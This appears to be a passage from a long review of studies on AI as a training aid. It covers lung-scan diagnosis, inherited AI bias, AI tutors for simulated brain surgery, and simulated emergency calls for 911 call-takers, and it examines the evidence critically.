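Withholding the recommendation may also be harder in technical work. Someone who reads that milk contains carbohydrates needs only one more step to choose a meal. A technician who reads that the pressure downstream has not changed needs several more steps, and could draw the wrong conclusion from a correct explanation. On a simulator, an instructor can let the technician make this mistake and then explain it.

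## Medical novices learning to read lung scans with AI

The meal experiments tested online volunteers for a few minutes on a subject that few of them needed to master. *Tool and Tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered field experiments with people who had more reason to learn, 576 medical novices at a Chinese teaching hospital who diagnosed lung cancer from scans. Those who practised with an AI did better afterwards without it. They improved even though the AI gave them recommendations, which produced no measurable learning in Gajos and Mamykina's experiments.

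### The two experiments

The novices had to judge whether nodules, small spots in the lung, were malignant. A missed cancer delays treatment, while a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary operation. The AI marked each nodule's location, gave a probability that it was malignant, and listed diagnostic features that doctors also use. For example, a nodule with a spiky edge is more likely to be cancer than one with a smooth edge.

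The features were the part of the display closest to an explanation. A novice can confirm from the scan that the edge is spiky, but this doesn't show that the edge influenced the AI's probability. A list of features can therefore teach novices well even if it doesn't accurately explain how the AI reached its probability.

The AI was right in 25 of 30 cases (83%). It gave only five wrong answers, the same number as in the Siemens factory experiment, so the study provides weak evidence of how novices handle the AI's mistakes.

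The first experiment involved 336 medical students, who went through training and later did a diagnostic task. They had the AI only in training, only in the later task, in both or in neither. Comparing the training-only group with students who never had the AI shows what students learned from it. Comparing the task-only group with those same students shows how much the AI helped while it was available.

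He and colleagues found both benefits, and the students who had the AI at both stages were the most accurate. Those students may have learned more about nodules before the task, which would have helped them judge the AI's advice. Their extra practice with the display could also explain the result. Comparing the four groups can't separate these explanations, because everyone who learned about nodules from the AI also got used to using it.

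The second experiment tested whether the AI could help early in practice and then be withdrawn. Novices who had the AI for the first half later did better without it than novices who had no AI. A version without the diagnostic features also improved later work, but by less.

So the novices could learn without being told the reasons for a diagnosis. This may be because a recommendation carries more information in a visual task. An AI's recommendation of the meal on the left doesn't reveal that avocados are high in fat. But a marked nodule with a high probability beside it is a labelled example of what cancer looks like, and a novice who sees enough of these may start to recognise the pattern. The features would then speed up learning by pointing out what the malignant nodules have in common.

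If this is right, an atlas of scans with confirmed diagnoses might teach much the same thing. It would also avoid the AI's mistakes, which affected one case in six. An AI's advantage is that it can label scans no expert has read yet.

Both experiments took place at one hospital, and unlike Sherlock's technicians, the novices were not tested again months later. The experiments show that the novices could work better once the AI was gone, but not how long the improvement lasted or whether it would carry over to another hospital's patients and scanners.

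### Why these novices learned

The AI's accuracy can't explain why these results differ from those of the meal experiments, because the simulated meal adviser was always right and the hospital's AI was not. The amount of practice is a more likely explanation. In Gajos and Mamykina's experiments, people had the AI's help with only one question about each fact, and the paid participants in the first experiment took a median of six minutes in total. Malignant nodules resemble one another, so each new scan gives novices another chance to learn the same pattern.

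According to a review, *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, medical students who trained with an AI on 100 cases became significantly better at finding hip fractures, and those with the lowest initial scores improved most. In another experiment, medical students who used an AI to learn to read chest X-rays did no better than a control group. These students had only 15 cases, and their AI was less accurate because it had to detect many different findings, while the other AI only had to detect hip fractures. Either the smaller number of cases or the lower accuracy could explain the difference in results.

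Practice over several rounds also seems to help. *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (2026) describes a pilot in which trainees and junior radiologists, all with at most three years' experience, learned to recognise cleft lips and palates in fetal scans. They went through four cycles of training and examination, with either an AI or traditional teaching. The pilot measured retention on a fixed set of 200 cases.

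| Result on the fixed cases, range over the four exams | Trained with AI | Traditional training |
|---|---|---|
| Clefts found, lower-scoring pair of groups | 67.6–71.8% | 55.2–63.3% |
| Clefts found, higher-scoring pair of groups | 85.9–90.3% | 77.5–83.5% |
| Healthy cases cleared, lower-scoring pair | 90.0–90.6% | 84.2–88.8% |
| Healthy cases cleared, higher-scoring pair | 95.0–97.8% | 93.9–96.9% |

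The groups that trained with AI found more clefts without raising more false alarms, so they weren't just reporting problems more readily. One participant who trained with AI improved from 87.5% accuracy in the first exam to 96% in the last. One with traditional training fell from 88.5% to 83.5% by the third exam, then rose to 94%. Individual results that vary this much make a pilot study hard to interpret. Participants may also have remembered particular scans because they saw the same cases repeatedly, although this would apply to both kinds of training.

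Motivation probably matters too. Medical students expect to need this skill, whereas most of the people who judged meals were unpaid volunteers or earned about a dollar. But motivated students don't always learn from an AI. *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students* (Alkattan, Alreshaid and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 82 dental students to a one-hour lesson, with or without AI, on judging how deeply decay had spread between teeth. Both groups studied the same 20 X-rays with the same teacher. The AI group saw each plain X-ray beside a copy with colours marking suspected decay.

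The next day, the students judged 60 tooth surfaces on new X-rays without AI. The 79 who finished had these average results:

| | AI, before | AI, after | No AI, before | No AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 60 | 30.0 | 27.7 | 28.8 | 27.4 |
| Average error, on a scale of 0 to 5 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Minutes to finish | 17.2 | 12.8 | 19.8 | 15.8 |

The AI did not significantly improve the students' scores. Alkattan and colleagues conclude that it made them more efficient, because the AI group finished the second test faster and only the other group's average error rose significantly. Neither result is convincing evidence of this. The AI group was already faster before the lesson, and both groups then sped up by about four minutes. The average error rose by similar amounts, 0.09 in one group and 0.12 in the other.

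Neither group learned anything measurable, so the experiment is weak evidence about AI in particular. An hour with 20 X-rays may be too short to teach this skill by any method. The test also measured how well people graded the depth of decay, while the AI only marked where decay might be. The lung AI, by contrast, gave a probability that was directly relevant to the novices' question.

Feedback may also explain the different results. When people judged meals with the AI's help, they saw only a confirmation that the program had recorded their answer. They learned from the same facts when they received them as feedback after answering. A hospital can provide such feedback during training by using old scans with known diagnoses. In ordinary clinical work, confirmation of a diagnosis may take weeks or never come, and a novice who relies on the AI to learn in the meantime cannot tell which of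 its lessons are wrong.

These studies differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference affected the results. To find out, researchers could give all novices the same lung scans and the same AI, and vary only whether they see the confirmed diagnosis after each answer, or only how many scans they practise on.

### Learning the AI's mistakes

Someone who learns from an AI's correct answers may also learn from its wrong ones. He et al. did not test whether their novices repeated the AI's systematic errors after they stopped using it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with a simpler task and a made-up disease.

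Their participants looked at simulated tissue samples, each a grid of dark and light cells, and diagnosed the disease according to which colour was more common. They had to show they understood this rule before starting. A simulated AI then labelled 60 samples as positive or negative. It was right on 50, the same 83% accuracy as the hospital's AI, but wrong on all ten samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

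In the second of three experiments, 100 people worked with this AI and 99 worked without it. Everyone then judged 25 more samples alone. While the AI was available, its users got 35% of the 40/60 samples wrong, compared with 6% for the other group. Afterwards, the AI's users still got 18% wrong, compared with 5% for the others. The AI's users made almost no mistakes on the other samples that had a right answer, so the AI had not made them careless in general.

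The AI's error also affected how people classified samples it had never labelled. The later set included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the rule could not classify. People who had used the AI put an average of 2.9 of these five in the category the AI had wrongly favoured, compared with 2.2 for people who had not.

In the third experiment, people who started with the AI misjudged 37% of the 40/60 samples while they had it and 33% after it was removed, a difference that was not statistically significant. Another group worked alone first and misjudged only 7%, but this rose to 37% when they got the AI, so practising alone had not protected them. When asked afterwards, about 81% of all participants said they had noticed that the AI made mistakes.

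Vicente and Matute suggest that people may have absorbed the AI's wrong classification, or may have stopped looking carefully and been slow to start again. The second explanation seems less likely for the third experiment, where the errors persisted through 40 unaided samples, though the task can't rule it out.

Participants in these experiments already knew the correct rule, and could have counted cells if they were unsure. Someone learning to read lung scans has no such rule. If an AI consistently called one rare kind of tumour harmless, a novice could come to believe that it is.

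An average score could hide the problem. Suppose a novice correctly diagnoses 60% of all nodules before training, and 10 of every 100 nodules are of the kind that the AI gets wrong. After training, the novice is right on 75% of the common kinds and 30% of the rare kind:

0.75 × 90 + 0.30 × 10 = 70.5 correct out of 100

Overall accuracy has risen by more than ten points, while accuracy on the rare kind of case has halved. To detect this drop, a hospital would have to find out where its AI tends to fail and test novices separately on those cases, without the AI.

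A warning about AI errors may help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) gave 175 students the same tissue task but different information about the AI. The table shows how many of the 40/60 samples they got wrong.

| What people were told | Wrong with the AI | Wrong after the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
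| 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |

The last two messages mean the same thing, and their effects did not differ significantly. The only significant difference came late in the stage with the AI, between people who were told about the errors and people who were told nothing. After the AI was removed, the groups did not differ significantly. A second experiment gives better evidence of a lasting effect, since a general warning about errors and bias made people less likely to acquire the AI's bias. But in a third, people who had the AI and a warning still made more errors than people who worked alone.

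In the first of these experiments, the students who were told nothing about the AI's accuracy later estimated that 22% of its recommendations had been wrong. This was the closest of the three groups' estimates to the true figure of 17%. These students had a good idea of how often the AI failed but still followed its wrong recommendations more often. He and colleagues also warned their novices that the AI could be wrong, which may make novices more careful but doesn't identify the scans that need care.

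### When readers make the same mistakes

Hospitals often ask a second or third doctor to read a difficult scan, expecting one reader to notice what another missed. This works less well if they all learned from the same AI or are looking at its output. The quality of a joint decision depends on how accurate each reader is and how similar their errors are.

Suppose three readers are each right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, meaning that one reader's mistake on a scan doesn't make the others more likely to get that scan wrong. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

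0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If three readers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If they make all their errors on the same scans, every vote is unanimous and the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as one reader alone.

An AI could therefore make every reader more accurate without improving their joint decisions. If three independent readers are each right 75% of the time, their majority vote is right about 84% of the time. If all three instead copied an AI as accurate as the one in the hospital experiments, each reader's accuracy would rise to 83%, but the majority vote's would fall from 84% to 83%, because all three would make the same mistakes. They might also be more confident in those wrong diagnoses, since agreement among three doctors looks like strong evidence.

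The timing of the help can affect how similar people's errors are. Vicente and Matute did not study group decisions, but their second experiment can be used to estimate the effect. The table shows how often a majority of three people, chosen at random and judging separately, would be wrong, based on the error rates on the 40/60 samples.

| Use of the AI | One person wrong | Majority of three wrong |
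|---|---|---|
| Has it now | 35% | 28% |
| Had it earlier, now works alone | 18% | 9% |
| Never had it | 5% | 1% |

Majority voting almost eliminates errors among people who never had the AI and halves them among people who had it earlier, but it does little to reduce errors among people while they are using it. In this experiment, people's errors were more alike when the AI helped them during the task than when it helped them beforehand. The third experiment shows that the advantage of earlier help isn't guaranteed. Error rates were 37% during the AI's use and 33% afterwards, and the majority would be wrong 31% and 25% of the time, respectively.

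These figures come from an AI that always failed on one kind of sample. If an AI's mistakes followed no pattern, novices who trained with it would have no consistent error to learn, and their later errors would probably be less alike. They could still make the same mistakes as each other when using the AI on the same scan.

As a precaution, at least one reader could judge each scan before seeing the AI's output. That reader would lose the AI's help at first, and anyone who had trained with the same AI could still repeat its errors. For a more independent second opinion, a hospital could ask someone who had learned from confirmed diagnoses rather than from the AI.

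## An AI tutor for simulated brain surgery

Reading a scan is mostly pattern recognition, but a surgeon also has to learn how hard to press and how to move two instruments at once. A group at McGill University in Montreal has built AI tutors that teach these skills on a simulator. The AI assesses the trainee and explains which movements led to the assessment, so the explanation also serves as feedback.

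The group tested its tutors on 254 medical students in three randomised trials, published in 2022, 2024 and 2025. In the first two, students taught by the AI finished their practice with higher scores than students taught by humans, but an AI also did the scoring. In the third, students did best with a human teacher who could see the AI's data.

### From 270 measures to four

*The Virtual Operative Assistant* (Mirchi, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2020) describes the first tutor. Trainees remove a simulated tumour from the surface of the brain while trying to limit bleeding and damage to healthy tissue. They use an aspirator in one hand to remove the tumour and bipolar forceps in the other to hold tissue aside or seal a bleeding vessel. The simulator records the position of both instruments and the force on them, which an instructor cannot judge well by eye.

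The team first recorded 50 people doing this task. The 28 "skilled" participants were neurosurgeons, fellows and senior residents (doctors in the later years of surgical training), and the 22 novices were junior residents and medical students. The researchers calculated 270 measures from the recordings. A program then repeatedly added and removed measures to find the set that best separated the two groups, and ended up with four: the maximum force on the forceps, the rate of bleeding, the average distance between the tips of the two instruments, and the average acceleration of the forceps.

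The team used these measures to train a linear support vector machine, a classifier that multiplies each measure by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "skilled" and a negative one means "novice". They tested it by training it on 49 people, having it classify the remaining one, and repeating this for each person. It classified 46 of the 50 correctly (92%). All four mistakes were novices it classified as skilled, which is the more worrying kind of mistake in a system that decides when a trainee is ready to move on.

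The classifier could be less accurate for new people. With 270 candidate measures and only 50 participants, some measures could separate the groups by chance. All but one of the skilled participants were men, compared with 14 of the 22 novices, so a measure such as force might partly reflect strength. More fundamentally, the classifier learned what distinguishes experienced people from inexperienced ones, which isn't necessarily what makes an operation safe.

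### Turning the score into feedback

The measures have different units, so the program first standardises them:

z = (trainee's value − average of the training data) ÷ standard deviation

A z of 1.0 for force means that the trainee pressed one standard deviation harder than the average of the people in the training data. The total is then:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄ + b

Each w is a weight and b is a constant. The table shows the calculation for an imaginary trainee, with b set to zero.

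| Measure | Weight | Trainee's z | Contribution | Colour on screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum force on forceps | −0.6002 | 1.0 | −0.60 | Red |
| Rate of bleeding | −0.5106 | 0.5 | −0.26 | Red |
| Distance between tips | −1.4902 | −0.2 | +0.30 | Green |
| Acceleration of forceps | −0.2710 | 0.3 | −0.08 | Red |
| Total | | | −0.64 | |

The total is negative, so the trainee is a "novice". All four weights are negative, so a lower value is always better. The trainee kept the instruments slightly closer together than average, which helped, but pressed too hard and caused too much bleeding.

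The tutor presents this in stages. The first screen gives the classification, with a percentage for "skilled" and one for "novice". The second shows the two safety measures, force and bleeding, each with a red zone and a green zone. This trainee would be in the red zone for both and would have to repeat the operation before getting any feedback on movement. For each measure, the tutor praises what went well or explains what to change, and it has a video of a skilled surgeon showing the right technique.

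Suppose the trainee repeats the operation and brings force and bleeding down to just below average. These two measures now contribute almost nothing, and the total rises to about +0.22. The classification is now "skilled", but the trainee still has to reduce the acceleration of the forceps in the second stage.

This explanation is more faithful than most heatmaps because the tutor gives feedback on the same measures that produced the classification. It leaves out only the constant b, which affects the total but doesn't belong to any measure. But the boundary between red and green is the average of everyone in the training data, including novices, so a green result doesn't mean that the trainee has matched a neurosurgeon.

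On the advice of experienced neurosurgeons, Mirchi and colleagues chose to teach the safety measures first, in line with how hospitals already teach neurosurgery. Following the weights would have meant starting with the distance between the tips, since its weight is about two and a half times that of force. But a large weight means that a measure helps to separate skilled people from novices, not that a mistake would do more harm. The classifier would give almost no weight to a dangerous error that neurosurgeons and students were equally likely to make.

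Teaching safety first also keeps a good score on one measure from offsetting unsafe scores on others, which can happen when scores are added up. If the imaginary trainee had kept the tips 0.7 standard deviations closer than average, rather than 0.2, that measure would have contributed +1.04 and the total would have been +0.11. The classifier would have classified the trainee as skilled despite the same excessive force and bleeding. The tutor would still have made the trainee repeat the operation, because it requires a pass on each safety measure.

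### The first trial

In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 70 medical students with no surgical experience to three groups. All practised removing the tumour five times, for up to five minutes each, with five-minute breaks in between. During the breaks, 23 students got feedback from the Virtual Operative Assistant and 24 got it from one of two senior residents, who had watched the operation remotely and followed a standard script. The other 23 got no feedback and used the time to reflect and set their own goals. Everyone then did a longer, more realistic operation on the simulator.

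The main measure was a score from a second AI, the Intelligent Continuous Expertise Monitoring System (ICEMS). It rates performance every 0.2 seconds from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert) and averages the ratings. Surgeons who didn't know each student's group also rated videos of the realistic operation on a seven-point scale.

| | AI tutor | Remote instructor | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICEMS score, first practice | −0.57 | −0.60 | −0.53 |
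| ICEMS score, fifth practice | 0.14 | −0.62 | −0.56 |
| Surgeons' rating, realistic operation | 4.63 | 4.40 | 3.86 |

Only the students with the AI tutor improved on the AI's score, and they also scored 0.53 points higher on it than the instructors' students in the realistic operation. The surgeons' overall ratings did not differ significantly between any of the groups. The AI tutor's students averaged 0.23 points higher than the instructors', but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.59 points lower to 1.06 higher, so the ratings don't show that the two kinds of teaching were equally good.

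The tutor's students improved on three of its four measures, but their rate of bleeding did not differ significantly from the other groups' because it varied so much between people. All 23 had still passed the safety stage, whose measures include bleeding. When a measure varies this much, a trainee could pass on one lucky attempt.

The human teaching was also weaker than usual because the pandemic prevented instructors from standing beside the students or guiding their hands. The AI saved about 53 hours of instructors' time over 13 weeks, but 22 of the 23 students who used it said they would prefer to learn from both an AI and an expert.

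### Side effects of teaching to four measures

A trainee who concentrates on four numbers may neglect the rest of the operation. To check for this, Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues compared the first and fifth practice operations of the students from the first trial who had either the AI tutor or no feedback (*AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies*, 2023). They analysed 180 measures and used 14 neurosurgeons as a benchmark.

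The researchers found 52 measures outside the curriculum that changed significantly in the AI group but not in the group without feedback. They did not correct for the number of tests. Even if the tutor had no effect, testing 180 measures would produce about nine significant changes by chance (0.05 × 180), so chance could explain some of the 52 but not most of them. Many of the measures also overlap, such as hand speed over the whole operation and hand speed while removing the tumour.

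One good change was that, after training, students with the AI tutor removed healthy tissue more slowly than students without feedback. The difference was about three-quarters of the neurosurgeons' average rate. But the AI tutor's students also moved their dominant hand, which held the aspirator, more slowly, by about half the neurosurgeons' average speed. This took them further from the expert benchmark. They removed the tumour more slowly too, by about a third of the neurosurgeons' average rate.

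This is unsurprising given the four measures. The tutor trained students to reduce force, bleeding, acceleration and the distance between their instruments, but it did not measure how much tumour they removed. Someone who held the instruments close together and barely touched the brain could do well on all four. Mirchi and colleagues had anticipated something like this when they asked whether such a tutor makes people more skilled or teaches them to "cheat" the algorithm. Part of the improvement in safety may have come from the slowness, since a student who removes less tissue overall will tend to remove less healthy tissue.

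It is less clear that the students became worse surgeons. A beginner should probably work more slowly than a neurosurgeon. In the first trial, the surgeons who rated the videos also gave the AI's students higher marks for economy of movement than they gave students without feedback. Fazlollahi and colleagues suggest that separate measures don't capture how movements combine. They conclude that experts should weigh the gains and losses before a hospital adopts such a curriculum. A simple precaution would be to add the amount of tumour removed to the measures a trainee has to pass.

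### Feedback during the operation

The first tutor gave feedback only after each attempt, when the trainee could no longer correct the mistake. So the group turned ICEMS, the AI that had done the scoring, into a tutor that gives spoken feedback during the operation. According to *Continuous monitoring of surgical bimanual expertise using deep neural networks*, the developers trained ICEMS on data from both experts and novices because experts sometimes move in ways that look unskilled, and it had to learn which features were specific to experts.

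Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills*, explain how it teaches:

1. Six neural networks process the simulator's data every 0.2 seconds. One gives the overall score from −1 to 1.
2. The other five monitor the risk of bleeding, the risk of damaging healthy tissue, the force on each instrument, and how the trainee uses the two instruments together. They estimate what an expert's values would be at that point in the operation.
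3. If the trainee differs from the expert estimate by more than one standard deviation for at least a second, the system counts an error.
4. A recorded voice tells the trainee what to correct.
5. After the operation, the system shows the trainee ten-second clips of the errors, up to six in total.

Unlike the first tutor, ICEMS can correct trainees for using too little force with the forceps as well as too much. This should help prevent the overcorrection that "less is better" encourages. But its instructions explain less than the first tutor's weights, which show how much each measure counted towards the classification. The instructions specify what to change without showing how much the error affected the overall score.

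The second trial compared this tutor with in-person instructors. Of the 97 students, 33 trained with ICEMS, 32 trained with one of two senior residents, and 32 saw only their results on five measures after each attempt. The residents could talk during the operation and demonstrate techniques. They did not know which measures the AI used.

In the fifth practice operation, the AI's students scored 0.33 points higher than the residents' students and 0.27 higher than those who saw only their results. Then everyone did the realistic operation without help:

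| Realistic operation | AI tutor | Instructor in the room | Results only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICEMS score | −0.23 | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Surgeons' rating, out of 7 | 4.30 | 4.11 | 3.47 |

The ICEMS scores did not differ significantly. Yilmaz and colleagues suggest that the harder task may have needed a larger sample or more repetitions, and think it less likely that the skill failed to transfer. The AI group's lead in the fifth practice may also have come partly from the AI's help, because students were still getting its instructions on what to correct. In the first trial, where students got feedback only between attempts, the AI group kept most of its lead in the realistic operation.

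*A new role for intelligent tutors powered by AI in brain surgery?*, an announcement by The Neuro, the McGill institute where the group works, reported that expert instruction alone led to poorer learning outcomes. That is a fair description of the results for the last practice operation, but not for the realistic one.

The surgeons' ratings give the AI some independent support. Its students got significantly higher overall ratings than students who saw only their results, while the instructors' students did not. The AI's students also did better than both other groups at controlling bleeding, scoring 4.9 points compared with 3.69 for the instructors' students.

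Students taught by residents unexpectedly pressed harder with the forceps from the second practice operation onwards, moving away from the expert level, and their risk of damaging tissue rose. A resident watching a student's hands can't see how much force the student is applying, and may be watching the aspirator when the forceps cause the problem. This suggests giving the AI's measurements to the human teacher.

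### A human teacher with the AI's data

Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance*, tested this with 87 medical students. ICEMS detected errors in the same way for everyone, but the students heard about them differently:

- 30 students heard the AI's own voice.
- 29 heard a resident, who read out the AI's exact words whenever a coloured indicator signalled an error.
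- 28 heard a resident who saw the same indicators but could decide what to say.

The students first practised once without help, then four times with it, then once more without it. Finally, they did the realistic operation alone.

In the fifth practice, the last with help, students with personalised teaching scored 0.26 points higher than those with the AI alone, and students who heard a human read the AI's words scored 0.23 points higher. In the sixth practice, without help, overall scores did not differ significantly, although the personalised group had lower risks of bleeding and tissue damage than the AI group. In the realistic operation, the average scores were −0.14 for personalised teaching, −0.32 for a human reading the AI's words and −0.35 for the AI alone. The personalised group scored 0.20 points higher than the AI group (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.34).

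The personalised group had no overall lead in the familiar task but, oddly, had one a few minutes later in a harder task, the realistic operation. Giglio and colleagues suggest that tiredness may have hidden the difference in the sixth practice. Perhaps the resident also taught something more general, such as how to plan the removal of a tumour, that mattered only in the harder task. The lead in the harder task may also be partly luck. The trial would need repeating to settle this.

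A repeat would also need more teachers. One resident taught all 28 students in the personalised group, while two others read the script. If that resident was a good teacher, the students might have done just as well without the AI's data. The trial shows that this resident with the data taught better than the AI did alone, but it can't show how much the data helped, because no group had a human who taught freely without it.

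Students who heard a human read the script outperformed the AI group in the fifth practice, but in the realistic operation the two groups differed by only 0.03 points. A commentary by Pugh, Alikhani and Rodman (2025), *Intelligent, Human-Centric Delivery Is Needed to Maximize AI*, overstates this result by saying that the human-voice group did better in both. A human voice may have made students more attentive to the instructions without helping them learn more.

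Students who received the personalised teaching reported more negative emotions, such as frustration, after the trial than the AI group did, and found the material more mentally demanding. Pugh and colleagues point out that some difficulty can make learning last longer, but nobody retested these students later.

This approach also requires a surgeon to be present throughout, which gives up the saving in teachers' time that made the AI attractive. A hospital could use human teachers for only part of the training. Giglio and colleagues propose that experts first explain the goals of the operation and then use the AI's error data in later sessions. They cite an earlier crossover trial in which feedback from ICEMS improved the performance of students who had already learned from an expert.

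The group is also looking for ways to improve the AI's teaching. A trial registration, Veeva's *Effect of intelligent tutor induced pausing on learning simulated surgical skills*, describes a trial comparing spoken feedback alone with feedback that also pauses the operation, with or without a video of an expert. Pausing, which is often impossible in an operating theatre, would give the trainee time to think about a mistake.

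### When the teacher is also the examiner

ICEMS supplied the main score in all three trials and also taught the students in the last two. Students who spend an hour learning to satisfy five of its measures will probably score better on it, whether or not they have become better at surgery. In the first trial a different AI taught the students, but the four measures it taught were among the 16 that ICEMS used.

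Fazlollahi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that the surgeons' rating scale may also have favoured the instructors' students, who had been taught all six of its categories. The AI's students did much better on the AI's scale and about as well on the surgeons' scale, which is a reasonable result for the AI. They also improved on eight of the measures that the tutor had not taught. However, ICEMS failed to detect improvements among the instructors' students that the surgeons' ratings had picked up. It may be poor at recognising things that humans teach well, such as a systematic plan for removing the tumour.

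In the second trial, the correlation between the AI's scores and the surgeons' average ratings was 0.22. Students' ranks on one scale would therefore account for only about 5% of the variation in their ranks on the other (0.22² ≈ 0.05), which casts doubt on Yilmaz and colleagues' suggestion that the two scales might be interchangeable.

The surgeons' ratings aren't a reliable standard either. The correlation between the two raters was only 0.26, and they agreed on exact ratings hardly more often than chance would predict. With ratings this noisy, a trial of about 30 people per group could easily miss a real difference between two ways of teaching, so the lack of a significant difference in them is weak evidence that the AI and the instructors taught equally well.

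The third trial partly avoids the problem because all three groups got feedback on the same errors. If learning to meet ICEMS's criteria inflated scores, it should have done so in every group, which makes the comparison fairer than in the earlier trials. But ICEMS still provided both main outcomes, so no surgeon's rating confirms that the students with personalised teaching operated better.

Two meta-analyses published in 2026 pooled these trials with others. In *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, Hanna, Gad and colleagues (2026) included four studies with 268 people. People taught by AI scored 0.25 points higher on the ICEMS scale than those taught by humans, but the difference was not significant, and it fell to zero when the 2022 trial was left out. For that trial, they had used the 0.76-point gap from the last practice operation rather than the smaller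 0.53-point gap from the realistic one.

The surgeons' ratings in this meta-analysis favoured the AI by 0.20 points, which was barely significant. But 80% of the weight came from a Taiwanese pilot study of stitching that had a high risk of bias, and leaving out any one study made the result non-significant.

Shah, Mashayekhi and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training*, combined three trials with 281 people and found no significant difference on either scale. The trials' ICEMS results were so inconsistent that their average means little. The analysis left out the 2024 trial but included one that tested a different AI tutor with 124 students. In that trial, the AI's students received an average rating of 3.90, compared with 4.20 for the human teachers' students. Shah and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence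 as low to very low.

Both meta-analyses classified residents reading the AI's words aloud as human teaching. Comparing the AI with these residents tests whether it matters who delivers the AI's feedback, not whether an AI teaches better than a surgeon. The pooled results therefore provide even less evidence about ordinary human teaching than the number of trials suggests.

Independent tests would help, because the same laboratory developed the tutors and ran all three McGill trials. Recai Yilmaz, an author of all three, has a pending patent on methods for continuously monitoring performance. This doesn't make the results wrong, and the group published the side effects of its first tutor. Other researchers could test ICEMS with their own instructors and measure an outcome that neither ICEMS nor the instructors had taught, such as how much tumour and healthy tissue the student removed.

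### From the simulator to patients

Students practised operating for at most 25 minutes before the realistic task in the first two trials, and for at most 30 in the third. The second and third trials each took a single session of about 90 minutes, and none of the three retested students on a later day. Fazlollahi and colleagues describe the realistic operation as a test of learning and retention, but students did it straight after practising.

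Even after training, the students were far from expert. Those taught by the AI averaged −0.2 in the fifth practice of the second trial, still on the novice side of the scale. It is unclear whether many more hours with the tutor would bring them close to a surgeon's level or they would stop improving once they had learned the few measures it uses.

The realistic operation tests only whether skills transfer to a harder task on the same simulator. Mirchi and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they had designed a trial to assess trainees in live operations, but the trials of 2022, 2024 and 2025 all assessed trainees on the simulator, and none measured patient outcomes. The group has been developing a test with animal brains, which would involve real tissue.

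Skills learned on simulators can carry over to surgery. *Validation of a synthetic lumbar spinal endoscopy simulator* (2026) reports a study that randomly assigned 40 medical students to simulator training or no training, to test whether the skills transferred to real surgery. The trained students typically took 61 seconds to do the procedure, compared with 123 for the others, and the supervising surgeon intervened about once rather than four or five times. The simulator had no AI tutor, so the study shows that transfer can be tested this way, but not that skills taught by an AI would transfer.

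The closest evidence from real operations comes from a Chinese trial that Hanna and colleagues summarise. Eighteen surgeons who were still learning to remove gallbladders each did five supervised operations. After each one, some of them had a 30-minute session with a coach who used an AI's report on the video, while the rest reviewed their operations alone. The coached surgeons improved more in both performance and safety. As in the third McGill trial, a human taught using the AI's data, and no group was coached without it. The coaching may therefore have worked because of the AI's report, or because the surgeons spent the half hour with an experienced colleague instead of alone.

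## Training emergency call-takers in Nashville

To judge an emergency call, a teacher has to work out what the call-taker asked, when they asked it and what else they should have asked. Researchers at Vanderbilt University and Nashville's emergency communications department have built a system that does this for practice calls. A language model plays the caller, and the trainee handles the call on the same kind of phone equipment they will use at work. A written debrief then explains each protocol step the trainee did or missed.

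*Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (Chen and Ma, 2026) reports that 190 people used the system over six months. The system's debriefs mostly agreed with those of experts, but the researchers did not measure whether trainees handled real calls any better.

The department wanted help because trainers are scarce. Many US emergency centres lack more than a quarter of the staff they need, and training one new call-taker can take up to 720 hours of one-to-one instruction. The experienced staff who provide it can't answer calls while they teach.

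### Playing the caller

Traditionally, an experienced dispatcher plays the caller while an instructor coaches the trainee. Chen, Chason and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Sim911* that a class of 12, each taking 60 practice calls, used at least 84 hours of experienced staff's time. Even so, trainees met only 48% of incident types in their first three-day programme. Four of the 33 practice scenarios the researchers reviewed involved vulnerable callers, such as people who speak limited English.

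Sim911, the part of the system that simulates callers, works in four steps:

1. A training officer chooses an incident and a caller, for example a car crash in severe weather, reported by an adult who is homeless and speaks limited English.
2. The program finds similar calls in an archive of 11,841 real ones. It gives them to the language model along with local addresses, a map and the protocols.
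3. The language model writes the caller's replies as the conversation goes on.
4. Before the trainee hears a reply, other programs check that it fits the chosen incident and that any address in it exists. If it fails, the language model tries again, up to three times.

The archive and the checks raised the share of addresses that Google Maps could locate from 61%, for the language model GPT-4o by itself, to 99% for the full system. The simulated callers can also respond to a trainee's mistakes. In one practice call about an abandoned car, the trainee described the car as red, and the caller replied that they hadn't mentioned a colour and that it was grey.

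Nine of the ten people who completed a survey thought Sim911 was at least as good as human-led training. Six of the ten were training officers and only two were trainees, so the survey gives little evidence of what trainees thought of Sim911 and no evidence of how much they learned.

According to Chen and Ma, training staff who tried an early version of the system found that varying the callers mattered more than adding types of incident, which the researchers had first assumed would make training better. A heart attack reported by a calm native speaker requires different skills from one reported by someone panicking in a second language. The system now offers 100 combinations of caller age, emotion, language and vulnerability.

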